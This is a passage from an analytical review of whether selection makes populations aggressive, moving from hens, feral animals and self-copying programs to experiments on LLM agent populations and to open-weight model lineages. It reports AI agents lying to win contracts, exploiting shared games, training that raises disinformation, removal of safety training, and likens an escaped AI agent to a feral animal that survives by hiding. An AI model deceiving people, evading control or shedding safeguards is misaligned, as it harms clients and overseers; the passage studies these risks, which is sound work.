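The company had measured production in single-bird cages, so its hens could not have laid more by pecking their neighbours. Their aggression was probably a correlated trait, meaning that whatever made them lay well alone also made them more likely to injure other hens when housed together. Chance may also have contributed, because there was only one such line. Either way, the company could not have detected the damage from its single-cage tests.

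When hens do share cages, aggression can pay directly. Muir and colleagues distinguish a gene's direct effect, on the hen that carries it, from its associative effect on each of her cage mates. Let d be the number of eggs that a carrier gains, s the number that each cage mate loses, and n the number of hens in the cage. Each carrier then changes the output of the whole cage by

d − (n − 1)s

Suppose a gene for pecking makes a hen lay five more eggs a year but makes each of her eleven cage mates lay one fewer. A breeder who keeps the best individual layers from cages of unrelated hens will select for the gene, because carriers lay more than their cage mates. But each carrier lowers the cage's total by six eggs, and once all twelve hens peck, each lays six fewer than if none did. A breeder who keeps or rejects whole cages will therefore select against the gene from the start.

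A breeder can also get some of this benefit while still choosing individuals. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept Japanese quail 16 to a cage, some with half-siblings and others with birds chosen at random, and selected individuals for their weight at 43 days. The response to selection was about ten times as large among birds housed with relatives as among the others, where it was not significantly different from zero. A quail that bullied its cage mates stunted its own relatives, so its family produced fewer heavy birds to breed from. This is an example of assortment, because quail that carried genes for bullying tended to live with other carriers. The effect on violence was smaller, with fighting and cannibalism killing 6.6% of the birds housed with relatives and 8.5% of the others.

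Selecting groups has also worked in an insect and a plant. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* cites an experiment in which researchers selected groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and another in which researchers selected groups of a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, for leaf area. Selecting individuals didn't work in either species.

The hens' new peacefulness may not have extended beyond their home cages. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the behaviour of the three lines. In their home cages, group-selected hens fought less than unselected hens, and the commercial hens fought most. But when Craig and Muir matched birds in pairs, the group-selected hens were no gentler than the unselected ones, and group-selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to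 dominate them. Muir had selected for how hens performed in a cage with their sisters, not for how they behaved in other settings.

### Animals gone feral

If people stop choosing which animals breed, the temperament of domestic animals may change again. The evidence on this is much weaker, because feral animals usually have no comparison group and many have bred with wild relatives. In their review *Getting Back to Nature*, Gering and colleagues (2019) say that biologists have done little research on how escaped animals evolve, and that going feral is not simply domestication in reverse.

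Some of the change happens without evolution. A kitten that meets no people in its first weeks usually grows up afraid of them, even if its parents were pets. A population of cats can therefore start to behave like wild animals within one generation, with no change in its genes. An escaped AI agent might change just as quickly if its good behaviour depended on its owner's instructions and its copies no longer received them.

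Dingoes have lived mostly without human breeders since dogs reached Australia several thousand years ago. They generally avoid people, though some lose their fear where people feed them, and a few have attacked. Other feral animals also avoid people more often than they attack them. People trap and shoot the animals they notice, so a feral animal, like an unauthorised program, usually does better by hiding than by fighting.

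### Programs that copied themselves

Computer programs can reproduce without a breeder from the start. The ecologist Tom Ray built one such system, Tierra, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He placed a single program in a block of computer memory. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. The system occasionally changed bits at random, which produced variants. When the memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper removed programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made many errors. Ray did not score the programs. Those that copied themselves faster or avoided removal for longer left more copies.

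Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, so Ray called them parasites. A parasite was little more than half as long as its host, so it could reproduce faster, but it couldn't reproduce without a host.

Some hosts then evolved code that the parasites couldn't use. Others became hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to run their code, they captured its processing time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were closely related, and some of them began to cooperate by relying on each other's code to reproduce. Shorter programs then invaded by seizing control as it passed from one cooperator to the next.

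Tierra supports Hendrycks's position better than the foxes do. Exploitation appeared without anyone designing or selecting it, and it came back in a new form after cooperation evolved. But no program in Tierra attacked another. The permissions Ray set at the beginning determined which kinds of harm could evolve. He let programs read and run each other's code but not overwrite it, and only the reaper could delete anything, so the parasites harmed their hosts mainly by taking up space. These parasites could not have appeared if programs had been unable to run each other's code, and programs might well have evolved to overwrite each other if Ray had allowed it.

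In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) bred small neural networks without scoring them, and showed that the rules of survival can lead to either restraint or attack. They placed the networks in a row of cells. At every moment, each living network had some chance of putting a slightly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty, so networks that lived longer left more copies. The cause of death depended on the game the networks were playing.

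In one game, Atari's Boxing, a network fought an opponent that the game controlled. The network died when the match ended, which happened after two minutes or when either boxer reached 100 points. It also died if it fell behind on points. At first, the networks that spread were those that won quickly, but more restrained ones replaced them. These dodged punches, scored only when they needed to, and let the clock run out. In a stricter version, where a single punch from the opponent was fatal, the networks evolved to stand in a corner and punch constantly, which made the opponent back away without throwing a punch.

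So the same kind of network, in the same game, evolved to hold back under one rule and to attack continuously under another. The result is limited because the networks fought a fixed program, which had a weakness they found, and never fought each other. Schmidgall and Hays also reported the first solution they obtained for each task, so a second run might have ended differently.

### Networks that made their own mutations

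The accuracy of copying can also evolve, which makes it harder for designers to keep machines gentle by copying them exactly. In Tierra, the system supplied most of the mutations, but the neural networks in Shvartzman and Ram's *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) produced their own.

Each network inherited a string of 100 bits that encoded its structure and training settings. It learned its weights from scratch by training on two tasks at once, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of bits. The more digits a network recognised, the more offspring it could expect to have. It then copied its own string for those offspring, and any mistakes became mutations.

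Shvartzman and Ram ran a population of 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. The mutation rate fell 175-fold, to about 0.04 errors per copy. Networks that copied badly had many offspring whose code would not run, so selection favoured accuracy even though the researchers rewarded only digit recognition. For example, a mutant in generation 805 used one of its layers for recognising digits instead of copying, and its score on digits rose from 93% to 96%. But it made 5.5 errors per copy, only about 6% of its offspring could run, and its overall fitness was more than 90% lower than its parent's.

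Copying never became exact. At 0.04 errors per copy, 1,000 copies still contain about 40 mutations, so selection had new variants to act on in every generation. When Shvartzman and Ram showed the networks random images instead of digits, the mutation rate was 2.3 times as high. A designer who measured copying errors only under familiar conditions would have underestimated how often they occur under unfamiliar ones.

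The networks could not help or harm each other, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether aggression would spread. It does show how quickly software can evolve. A generation took about 17.5 minutes on eight processors, so all 6,000 generations took about ten weeks. Breeding a little over 50 generations of the Novosibirsk foxes took six decades.

### Robots that hid food and robots that shared it

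Two experiments from the same research group show how differently the networks that control robots can evolve when they can affect each other. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, bred robots to look for food. The robots scored points by staying near a food source that was too small for all of them. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. The networks of the highest-scoring robots supplied the next generation, with some random changes.

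At first, the robots flashed their lights at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their lights unintentionally revealed where it was. Other robots could then find the food faster by heading for the brightest part of the arena. Because this brought competitors, robots that flashed less near the food scored higher, and their descendants evolved to conceal the food's location.

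The robots never stopped flashing entirely. As the light became a poorer guide to food, a robot gained less by hiding its own, so selection against flashing weakened until new mutations balanced it. The population settled at a point where the lights gave little information about food, with a lot of variation between robots.

This behaviour is selfish but not aggressive, since no robot attacked another or took anything from it. The networks that evolved it were far too simple to have any idea of deceiving anyone. It evolved under breeder selection, where researchers wrote the scoring rule and controlled all reproduction. But the rule counted only a robot's own time at the food, which concealment increased.

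Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested when robots would evolve to share rewards. They simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it with the other seven. Under Hamilton's rule, sharing should evolve when relatedness exceeds the ratio of sharing's cost to its benefit. The researchers bred robots for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness, from unrelated robots to identical copies, and five cost-to-benefit ratios.

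The rule predicted the results accurately. For example, when a robot that shared lost half as much as the others gained, sharing evolved among robots with a relatedness of 0.75 but not among those with a relatedness of 0.25. The rule worked even though single mutations could change several behaviours at once, which Hamilton's original argument did not directly cover. But sharing suits the rule well because its losses and gains add up, unlike those of fighting in the Hawk–Dove game.

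The experiment supports Hendrycks's worry that copies of one AI model would favour each other over people, at least when the copies interact mostly with one another.

### Whose losses count

Having a breeder did not determine whether a population became exploitative or cooperative. Both exploitation and cooperation evolved in Tierra, where nobody chose the parents, and among robots whose scores and reproduction the researchers controlled. In Tierra, however, cheats soon evolved that exploited the cooperators.

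It mattered more whether individuals that harmed others had fewer descendants as a result. A robot that hid food lost nothing when its competitors went without. In Muir's cages, a hen that pecked others made him less likely to keep her family. The commercial hens don't fit this pattern, because they became dangerous without having had any neighbours to exploit. A breeder who never rewards aggression may therefore still need to test for it.

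Selection showed no general tendency to produce aggression in these results, which supports Boudry and Friederich. The results give less support to the idea that human control is enough to prevent it. The egg company controlled reproduction about as fully as a breeder can, yet its hens killed most of their companions when kept in shared cages without beak trimming.

The hen experiments probably apply to AI better than the others, because their results depended on what the breeder measured and not on anything special about hens. A developer who tests agents one at a time and then runs them together, on shared servers or with shared customers, is repeating the company's method. The robots' concealment should carry over too, since any agent that competes for a score may do better by withholding useful information. Tierra is a looser comparison. AI agents can run code that others wrote, much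 as the parasites did, but Ray's programs were tiny and could not plan, and no owner was paying for their computing time. The foxes give the least reason to expect gentleness to survive in a competitive market, since tameness put the foxes at no disadvantage.

A developer could follow Muir's example and select whole groups of agents by their combined results. This should discourage agents from sabotaging each other. It would not protect outsiders unless harm to them lowered the group's score, because a group that made money by cheating strangers would still score well.

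## What selection does to populations of language-model agents

Language-model agents can pass on instructions written in plain English, much as animals pass on genes. Researchers have started to breed populations of these agents, in which successful instructions spread and the rest die out. People sometimes confuse these experiments with studies in which an agent that loses a contest rewrites its own instructions, or in which developers train a model further on its messages that an audience preferred. Both methods can make agents more harmful, but neither lets one agent leave more copies than another.

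### A market that selects prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent took its place. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made the alterations. It was told to vary the text, but not which changes would help.

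Pilgrim and colleagues ran this market ten times under each of two payment rules. The first fined an agent 500 for every wrong answer. The second had no fine for errors but charged the agent 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word).

When errors cost money, accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. When tokens cost money, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

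The payment rules made selection severe. Under the fines, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units a round, and would have to be right 80% of the time to break even. Under the token charge, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round, and would have to write only 100 to break even. A typical founding agent therefore went bankrupt after about five rounds under either rule. Selection under the token charge was probably still under way when the runs ended, because even an agent that writes 160 tokens loses 60 units a round.

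The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them about the payments or the bankruptcies, so they could not have schemed to survive. Selection changed which prompts were common. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market told agents to double-check their calculations.

### Mutation bias and the neutral control

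The rewriting could have changed the population even without selection. A model asked to vary a set of instructions may habitually make them longer or more careful, and over many rewrites the prompts would move in that direction even if the agents gained nothing from it. This effect, called mutation bias, belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers differences between copies and their parents. Researchers who compare only the first and last generations cannot distinguish it from selection.

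To measure how the agents change without selection, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The population still had variation and heredity, but no type had an advantage in reproduction. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, and answers grew from 310 tokens to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with only ten runs, but both suggest that rewriting tends to make the agents more thorough.

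If that drift is real, before-and-after comparisons are misleading in both markets. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points under the fines but finished only 27 points above the neutral condition. Under the token charge, it fell by 27 points but finished 57 points below the neutral condition. Selection for short answers would then have reduced accuracy by about twice the observed fall. Answers also grew longer under the fines, but not significantly more than in the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused that.

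The family trees are further evidence of strong selection. About two agents per round were replaced in both the token market and the neutral condition. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived. When one line takes over, the rest of its founder's prompt can spread too, whether or not it saves tokens.

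### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model usually needs to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right, and Pilgrim and colleagues had turned off the feature that lets it reason at length before answering. Prompts that made the model write less therefore also removed steps of the calculation. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from selection.

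A correlation this strong makes it hard to select for one trait without changing the other. If it were fully heritable, a breeder who wanted shorter answers with no loss of accuracy would have to give up about 43% of the progress on length, by the same calculation that gave 5% for a correlation of 0.3. Egg companies had a similar problem when hens that laid well alone turned out to be dangerous in groups. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits that they already knew were linked, so their result shows that selection can damage a trait left out of the selection criteria, but not how often it will. It also gives no estimate of the correlation between ability and evasiveness, which matters most to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

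Pilgrim and colleagues compare the token-market agents to the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes, because the agents kept costs down while giving useless answers. This fits the broad meaning of selfishness, since the agents spread at their customers' expense. But it is not aggression, because the agents never met, could not take anything from one another, and one agent's wrong answer did not harm the others.

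The experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute about domestication. The agents became accurate when the market punished errors, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But when the market rewarded something other than accuracy, they became useless even though nobody wanted useless agents, which is what Hendrycks would expect. Real customers would soon drop a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice a similar decline in legal research or medical summaries, where checking an answer can take as long as producing it.

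Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. They present the experiment as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, not as a forecast for real markets.

### Generosity across generations

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game, using models that are now several generations old. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one member of each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so no agent could return a favour directly, but donors could see how a recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new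 agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this process ran for ten generations.

An agent that gives nothing keeps all its units and still benefits from others' gifts, so selecting the richest should favour meanness unless donors refuse to help mean agents. In the standard model that Vallinder and Hughes describe, a population that helps only those with a good record can resist free riders if

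qb > c

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit of a gift and c is its cost. Gifts double in value here, so donors must know the record more than half the time. The arrangement has the same weakness as a population of retaliators, because agents that give to anyone can become common by chance while everyone is generous.

Different models evolved in different directions under the same rules. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and developed increasingly elaborate ways to withhold help from free riders. Those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and those running on GPT-4o became less trusting. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, the Claude societies earned even more, but the other two gained nothing. Runs of the same model also differed, partly because they started with different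 strategies.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to selection. Each new agent knew the aim of the game and could work out a good strategy, which Pilgrim's agents could not do. There was also no neutral condition. Mutation bias is a real possibility, because models may pass on some kinds of content more readily than others. Vallinder and Hughes cite a study of stories that language models retold to each other, in which social and negative information survived better than other kinds, as it does when people retell stories. Models that repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions might similarly make those instructions more or less hostile, even if hostility earned the agent nothing.

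### Aggressive strategies in pairs

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested whether aggressive strategies could take over a population in which agents meet in pairs. Four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into programs that played one another for 1,000 rounds.

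The scores determined which agents reproduced in a Moran process, which ran until all 12 agents had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each condition.

With four agents of each attitude at the start, aggressive agents would have won a third of the runs by chance alone. They won between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. With eight aggressive agents at the start, they would have won 67% of the runs by chance, but they won between 12% and 65%. Selection therefore worked against aggression in every case, though in some only slightly.

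The cooperative strategies succeeded because they retaliated. Those that Claude wrote in response to the plainest prompt almost always cooperated with each other, but cooperated with aggressive opponents only about 30% of the time. They averaged 2.98 points a round against each other and 1.89 against aggressive strategies. Aggressive strategies averaged 1.89 against cooperative ones and only 1.00 against each other. The cooperative strategies therefore scored higher against both kinds of opponent, and aggressive strategies could win only by chance.

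Gemini 2.5 Flash was less resistant when the prompt disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. Against aggressive opponents, its aggressive strategies earned 1.29 and its cooperative ones 0.99. Against cooperative opponents, the aggressive strategies earned 1.80 and the cooperative ones 2.57. If we leave out the neutral agents, these scores imply that aggression spreads when it makes up more than about 72% of the population and shrinks below that. Eight aggressive agents out of 12 is 67%, close to that threshold, which may be why aggression won almost as often as it would by chance.

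### Mistakes and refined strategies

Mistakes made aggression more successful with every model and prompt. In some conditions, Zúñiga Bolívar gave each move a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Such mistakes disrupt cooperation, so they hurt strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, more than strategies that always defect. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in return, and they can keep retaliating until another accident stops them. In the long run they average 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without mistakes.

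Aggression won between 52% and 77% of the runs that included mistakes and started with an aggressive majority. Only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded the 67% expected by chance. So even in these conditions, selection seldom helped aggression, but it protected cooperation much less. The results with mistakes are probably more relevant, because agents in real use misread messages and lose connections.

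Zúñiga Bolívar also warns about asking models to criticise and improve their own strategies. With Claude, this raised the share of runs that aggression won from 2% to 23% when the three attitudes started equal. But the improved "aggressive" strategies were not very aggressive. They earned 2.43 a round against each other, much closer to the 3 of full cooperation than to the 1 of constant defection, and they cooperated almost as often as the strategies Claude had written to be cooperative. Because the types differed so little, luck had more influence on which one won, and it mattered less which one did.

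### Hundreds of agents in groups

Aggression did much better in a larger experiment. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each user chose one of six models and told it to take either an exploitative or a collective approach. The models wrote programs that played 20-round games in groups of four or 64. After each generation, the 64 highest-scoring users kept their choices. About one in ten of the rest switched to a random choice, and the remainder copied other users, favouring those with higher scores. This is cultural evolution, in which behaviour spreads by imitation while the users stay the same.

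Willis and colleagues used three games. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a fund, which doubles in value and is then shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute. In the common pool game, players draw on a stock that grows back, such as fish in a lake, and can take either a modest amount or twice as much.

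In five of the six combinations of game and group size, an exploitative choice was the most common at the end of all 100 simulations. The exception was the common pool game in groups of four, where a collective choice was always the most common. The result was clearest in the public goods game in groups of 64, where Claude Haiku 4.5 with exploitative instructions went from about 8% of users to 75% in an average of 14 generations. By the end of those runs, players earned only about 12% of the extra income cooperation could have brought them.

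Group size matters because a larger group spreads the harm from exploitation over more players. A player who contributes one unit to the public fund gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

The common pool game shows the same effect over time. If everyone takes the modest amount, the stock recovers fully after each round and every player earns 40 over the whole game. If everyone takes double, each player earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the stock is gone. Suppose that one player always takes double while the others hold back:

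| Group size | The player who takes double | Each of the others | Everyone, if all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 23 | 40 |
| 64 | 79 | 39 | 40 |

In a group of four, the greedy player gains only 6 because it soon depletes the stock it depends on. In a group of 64, it nearly doubles its income, and the others lose very little. But every player has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the stock disappears in one round.

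Small groups also let cooperative players benefit from playing together. If half of the players are collective and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective players. For groups of 64, the chance is less than one in ten billion billion. Willis and colleagues think all-collective groups helped collective players win the common pool game, because their members earned far more than other players and many users then copied them.

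### Stronger selection and selfish labels

In a later version of the paper, Willis and colleagues used three models and had users imitate peers with higher payoffs. They also varied how strongly a difference in payoffs affected the decision to copy. In groups of 64, between 23% and 36% of users ended up with collective instructions when payoffs had little influence, depending on the game, but only 3% to 6% did when payoffs had 16 times as much influence. This is good evidence that selection itself was removing the cooperative instructions, at least in large groups.

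Selfish instructions did not always lead to selfish conduct. In groups of four playing the common pool game under the strongest selection, only 12% of users had collective instructions, but the players achieved 94% of the possible gains from cooperation. Most users had chosen Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and told it to be selfish, and its selfish programs managed the stock well in small groups. Someone who read only the instructions would have thought this population much more harmful than it was.

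The games are a better test of selfishness than of aggression. Players who withhold contributions take advantage of the others without attacking them. Taking double from a shared stock is closer to aggression because it leaves less for everyone else, but the programs could not damage each other or seize what another had already earned.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Zúñiga Bolívar found that selection usually favoured cooperation, while Willis and colleagues found that it usually favoured exploitation. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the method of selection or the size of the population may explain the apparent conflict. The number of players in each game probably explains much of it.

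When two agents play each other, one can punish the other by defecting without harming anyone else. In a public goods game with 64 players, retaliation is weak and indiscriminate, because an agent that stops contributing lowers every other player's payoff by only about 3% of a unit, whether they cooperated or not. The results of Willis and colleagues support this explanation, because collective instructions did better in groups of four than in groups of 64. But it can't be the whole explanation, because exploitation also won every simulation of the public goods game in groups of four.

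Most of the other differences work in the same direction. Zúñiga Bolívar's matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gives retaliation much more time to work than 20 rounds do. The neutral strategies in that experiment also behaved much like the cooperative ones, so a population with equal numbers of each attitude was effectively two-thirds cooperative at the start. Luck also matters more among 12 agents than among 512, which makes it easier for a type to survive a small disadvantage.

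The results are therefore compatible. Selection tends to favour cooperation when agents meet the same partner many times and can punish it directly. It tends to favour exploitation when the harm is spread across many agents, so that each loses little. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to run the same strategies while changing one condition at a time.

### Agents that can read each other's code

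Agents might cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other before they act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's program. Some Kimi-K2 agents tried only to maximise their own score, some tried to do so without deception or exploitation, and some had instructions to deceive when it would help. Each pair of agents met ten times and could rewrite their programs between meetings.

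Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated how the shares of the three types would change, rather than breeding the agents. They measured the average score of each type against each of the others and put the scores into the replicator equation. The calculation leaves out any new type that might appear.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of all cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of all deceptive agents, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start. The cooperative agents may have succeeded because simple forms of tit-for-tat are easy to write and hard to exploit.

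The other game, the Coin Game, comes closer to a contest over resources. Two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points whenever its opponent collects a coin of the player's colour. The agents that simply maximised their score replaced both of the other types from any starting mixture.

Deception was not the winning approach in the Coin Game, and the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents in either game. But the cooperative agents did not survive in the Coin Game either. Agents designed to be gentle would lose out in such a game to agents instructed only to score well. The agents could read each other's code, but this did not protect the cooperative ones, perhaps because good strategies for moving around a grid are harder to write and judge than tit-for-tat.

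### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions after competing. In 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule, but the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, who compared the bidders' claims with their profiles.

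After bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. When deception was allowed, Qwen3-Max-Preview won 56% of contracts after this revision, up from 12% before. It also told more lies, and lies made up a larger share of what it said.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent reproduced and no rare type was introduced to see whether it would spread. Each agent also revised its instructions only once. The result is better described as learning, which can still spread deception if other agents copy what works.

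The agents also deceived before any revision. In bids of a single message, six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of cases, even when nobody had told them that they could deceive. The revision therefore made them better at something they were already doing. A population of such bidders would not need a mutation to introduce lying, because nearly all of them already lie when they want a contract.

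### Training on what an audience prefers

Further training changes the model itself, so the effects can carry over to every later copy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

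The process resembles breeding, except that the messages compete rather than the models. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for five kinds of harm, such as false claims about products and disinformation in posts. Across two models and two kinds of training, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The increases look larger as percentages than as counts. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in every hundred. False claims in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.3 to 2.6 in every hundred. Most messages contained no falsehoods, but a company that sends millions of messages would still spread many more falsehoods than before.

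Harm and success did not always rise together. One kind of training gave Qwen almost no advantage in sales, but its false claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per hundred. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell. Some of the change may therefore come from the training itself rather than from what the audience liked. To separate the two, researchers could train another copy of each model on randomly chosen messages, which would serve the same purpose as Pilgrim's neutral condition.

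The audience's tastes seem to have been fairly realistic in at least one case. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time. Competition for customers can also have good effects. In a simulated town described by Vallinder and Hughes, restaurants run by language models competed for diners and the quality of what they offered improved. Those diners gave feedback on what they had received, whereas El and Zou's audience judged only the messages.

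The table below compares the seven experiments. None of them gave agents a way to disable or destroy each other, so they are evidence about exploitation, deception and neglect more than about violence.

| Experiment | What varied | What was passed on | What selected | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Altered copies of prompts | Bankruptcy under the researchers' payment rules | Errors rose when tokens cost money and fell when errors did |
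| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Survivors' strategies, as advice to new agents | Wealth at the end of each generation | Generosity rose, changed little or fell, depending on the model |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude | Attitude | Scores in two-player games | Aggression usually lost ground, but mistakes helped it |
| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | Both, by imitation | Simulated users copying high scorers | Exploitation usually rose, especially in large groups |
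| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The agent's aim | Aim, in a calculation only | Average scores in the replicator equation | Cooperative agents lost the Coin Game but could hold their own in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | Nothing, since no agent reproduced | The agent's own review of its results | Deception rose from an already high level |
| El and Zou | Messages | Changes to the model's weights | A simulated audience | Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons |

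## How far AI systems reproduce today, and who decides what is copied

Outside the laboratory, people already copy and alter AI systems in large numbers, and some systems can copy themselves without help. Whether this amounts to evolution depends on what the copies inherit and why some systems are copied more than others. The most extensive records of this copying are for models whose developers have published the weights.

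### Families of published models

On Hugging Face, anyone can download a published model, alter it and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the records of 1.86 million models there to trace which came from which. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, five as fine-tuned versions and thirteen as compressed ones. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Some other families run to nearly 40 generations.

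Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the descriptions that accompany the models, including short tags, which give details such as the licence, languages and task, and longer documents called model cards. Models from the same family had much more similar tags than models picked at random, so the tags at least show heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense. But a fine-tuned model can keep its parent's tags and behave quite differently. Laufer and colleagues did not examine weights or behaviour, so their results don't show whether gentleness is heritable.

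Parent and child had different licences in 15% of 320,065 recorded inheritances. At that rate, only about a fifth of lines would keep their founder's licence for ten generations.

The changes also had a direction. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. By contrast, if every child changed 15% of its traits at random, it would share 85% of them with its parent but only about 72% with a sibling, because each would have changed different traits. The finding makes sense if people who fine-tune the same model tend to make the same changes. Support for many languages was dropped in favor of English alone, and model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent's.

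Licences became more permissive. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. When people released descendants of these models under a different licence, they most often chose one of two common licences without such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Hendrycks would expect constraints to disappear in this way, although a licence constrains the people who use a model rather than the model itself.

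Mutation bias may explain these trends better than selection does, although Laufer and colleagues interpret them as responses to environmental pressure. About 30% of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated, probably because fine-tuning software writes them. Cards would then get shorter even if models with short cards had no more descendants than the rest. To detect selection, researchers would have to count descendants and find, for example, that models with permissive licences had more.

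### Models without safety training

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish its weights, and other people then remove that training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models that people had altered in this way and published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each altered model. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that, when new software had made the training easier to remove.

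These counts are approximate, because a single AI classifier sorted the candidates and nobody checked the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models, or fewer than one in fifty. It reports that the number of new ones created grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. This growth doesn't show that selection favours them, because the number of models of every kind was growing too. A rise in their share of all models would be evidence of selection.

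Some altered models left far more copies than others. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 compressed versions, an average of more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged fewer than two. The cause could be the models' own traits, the producer's reputation, or the popularity of the models it started from. If reputation or popularity explains the difference, it would be weak evidence of what selection favours in the models.

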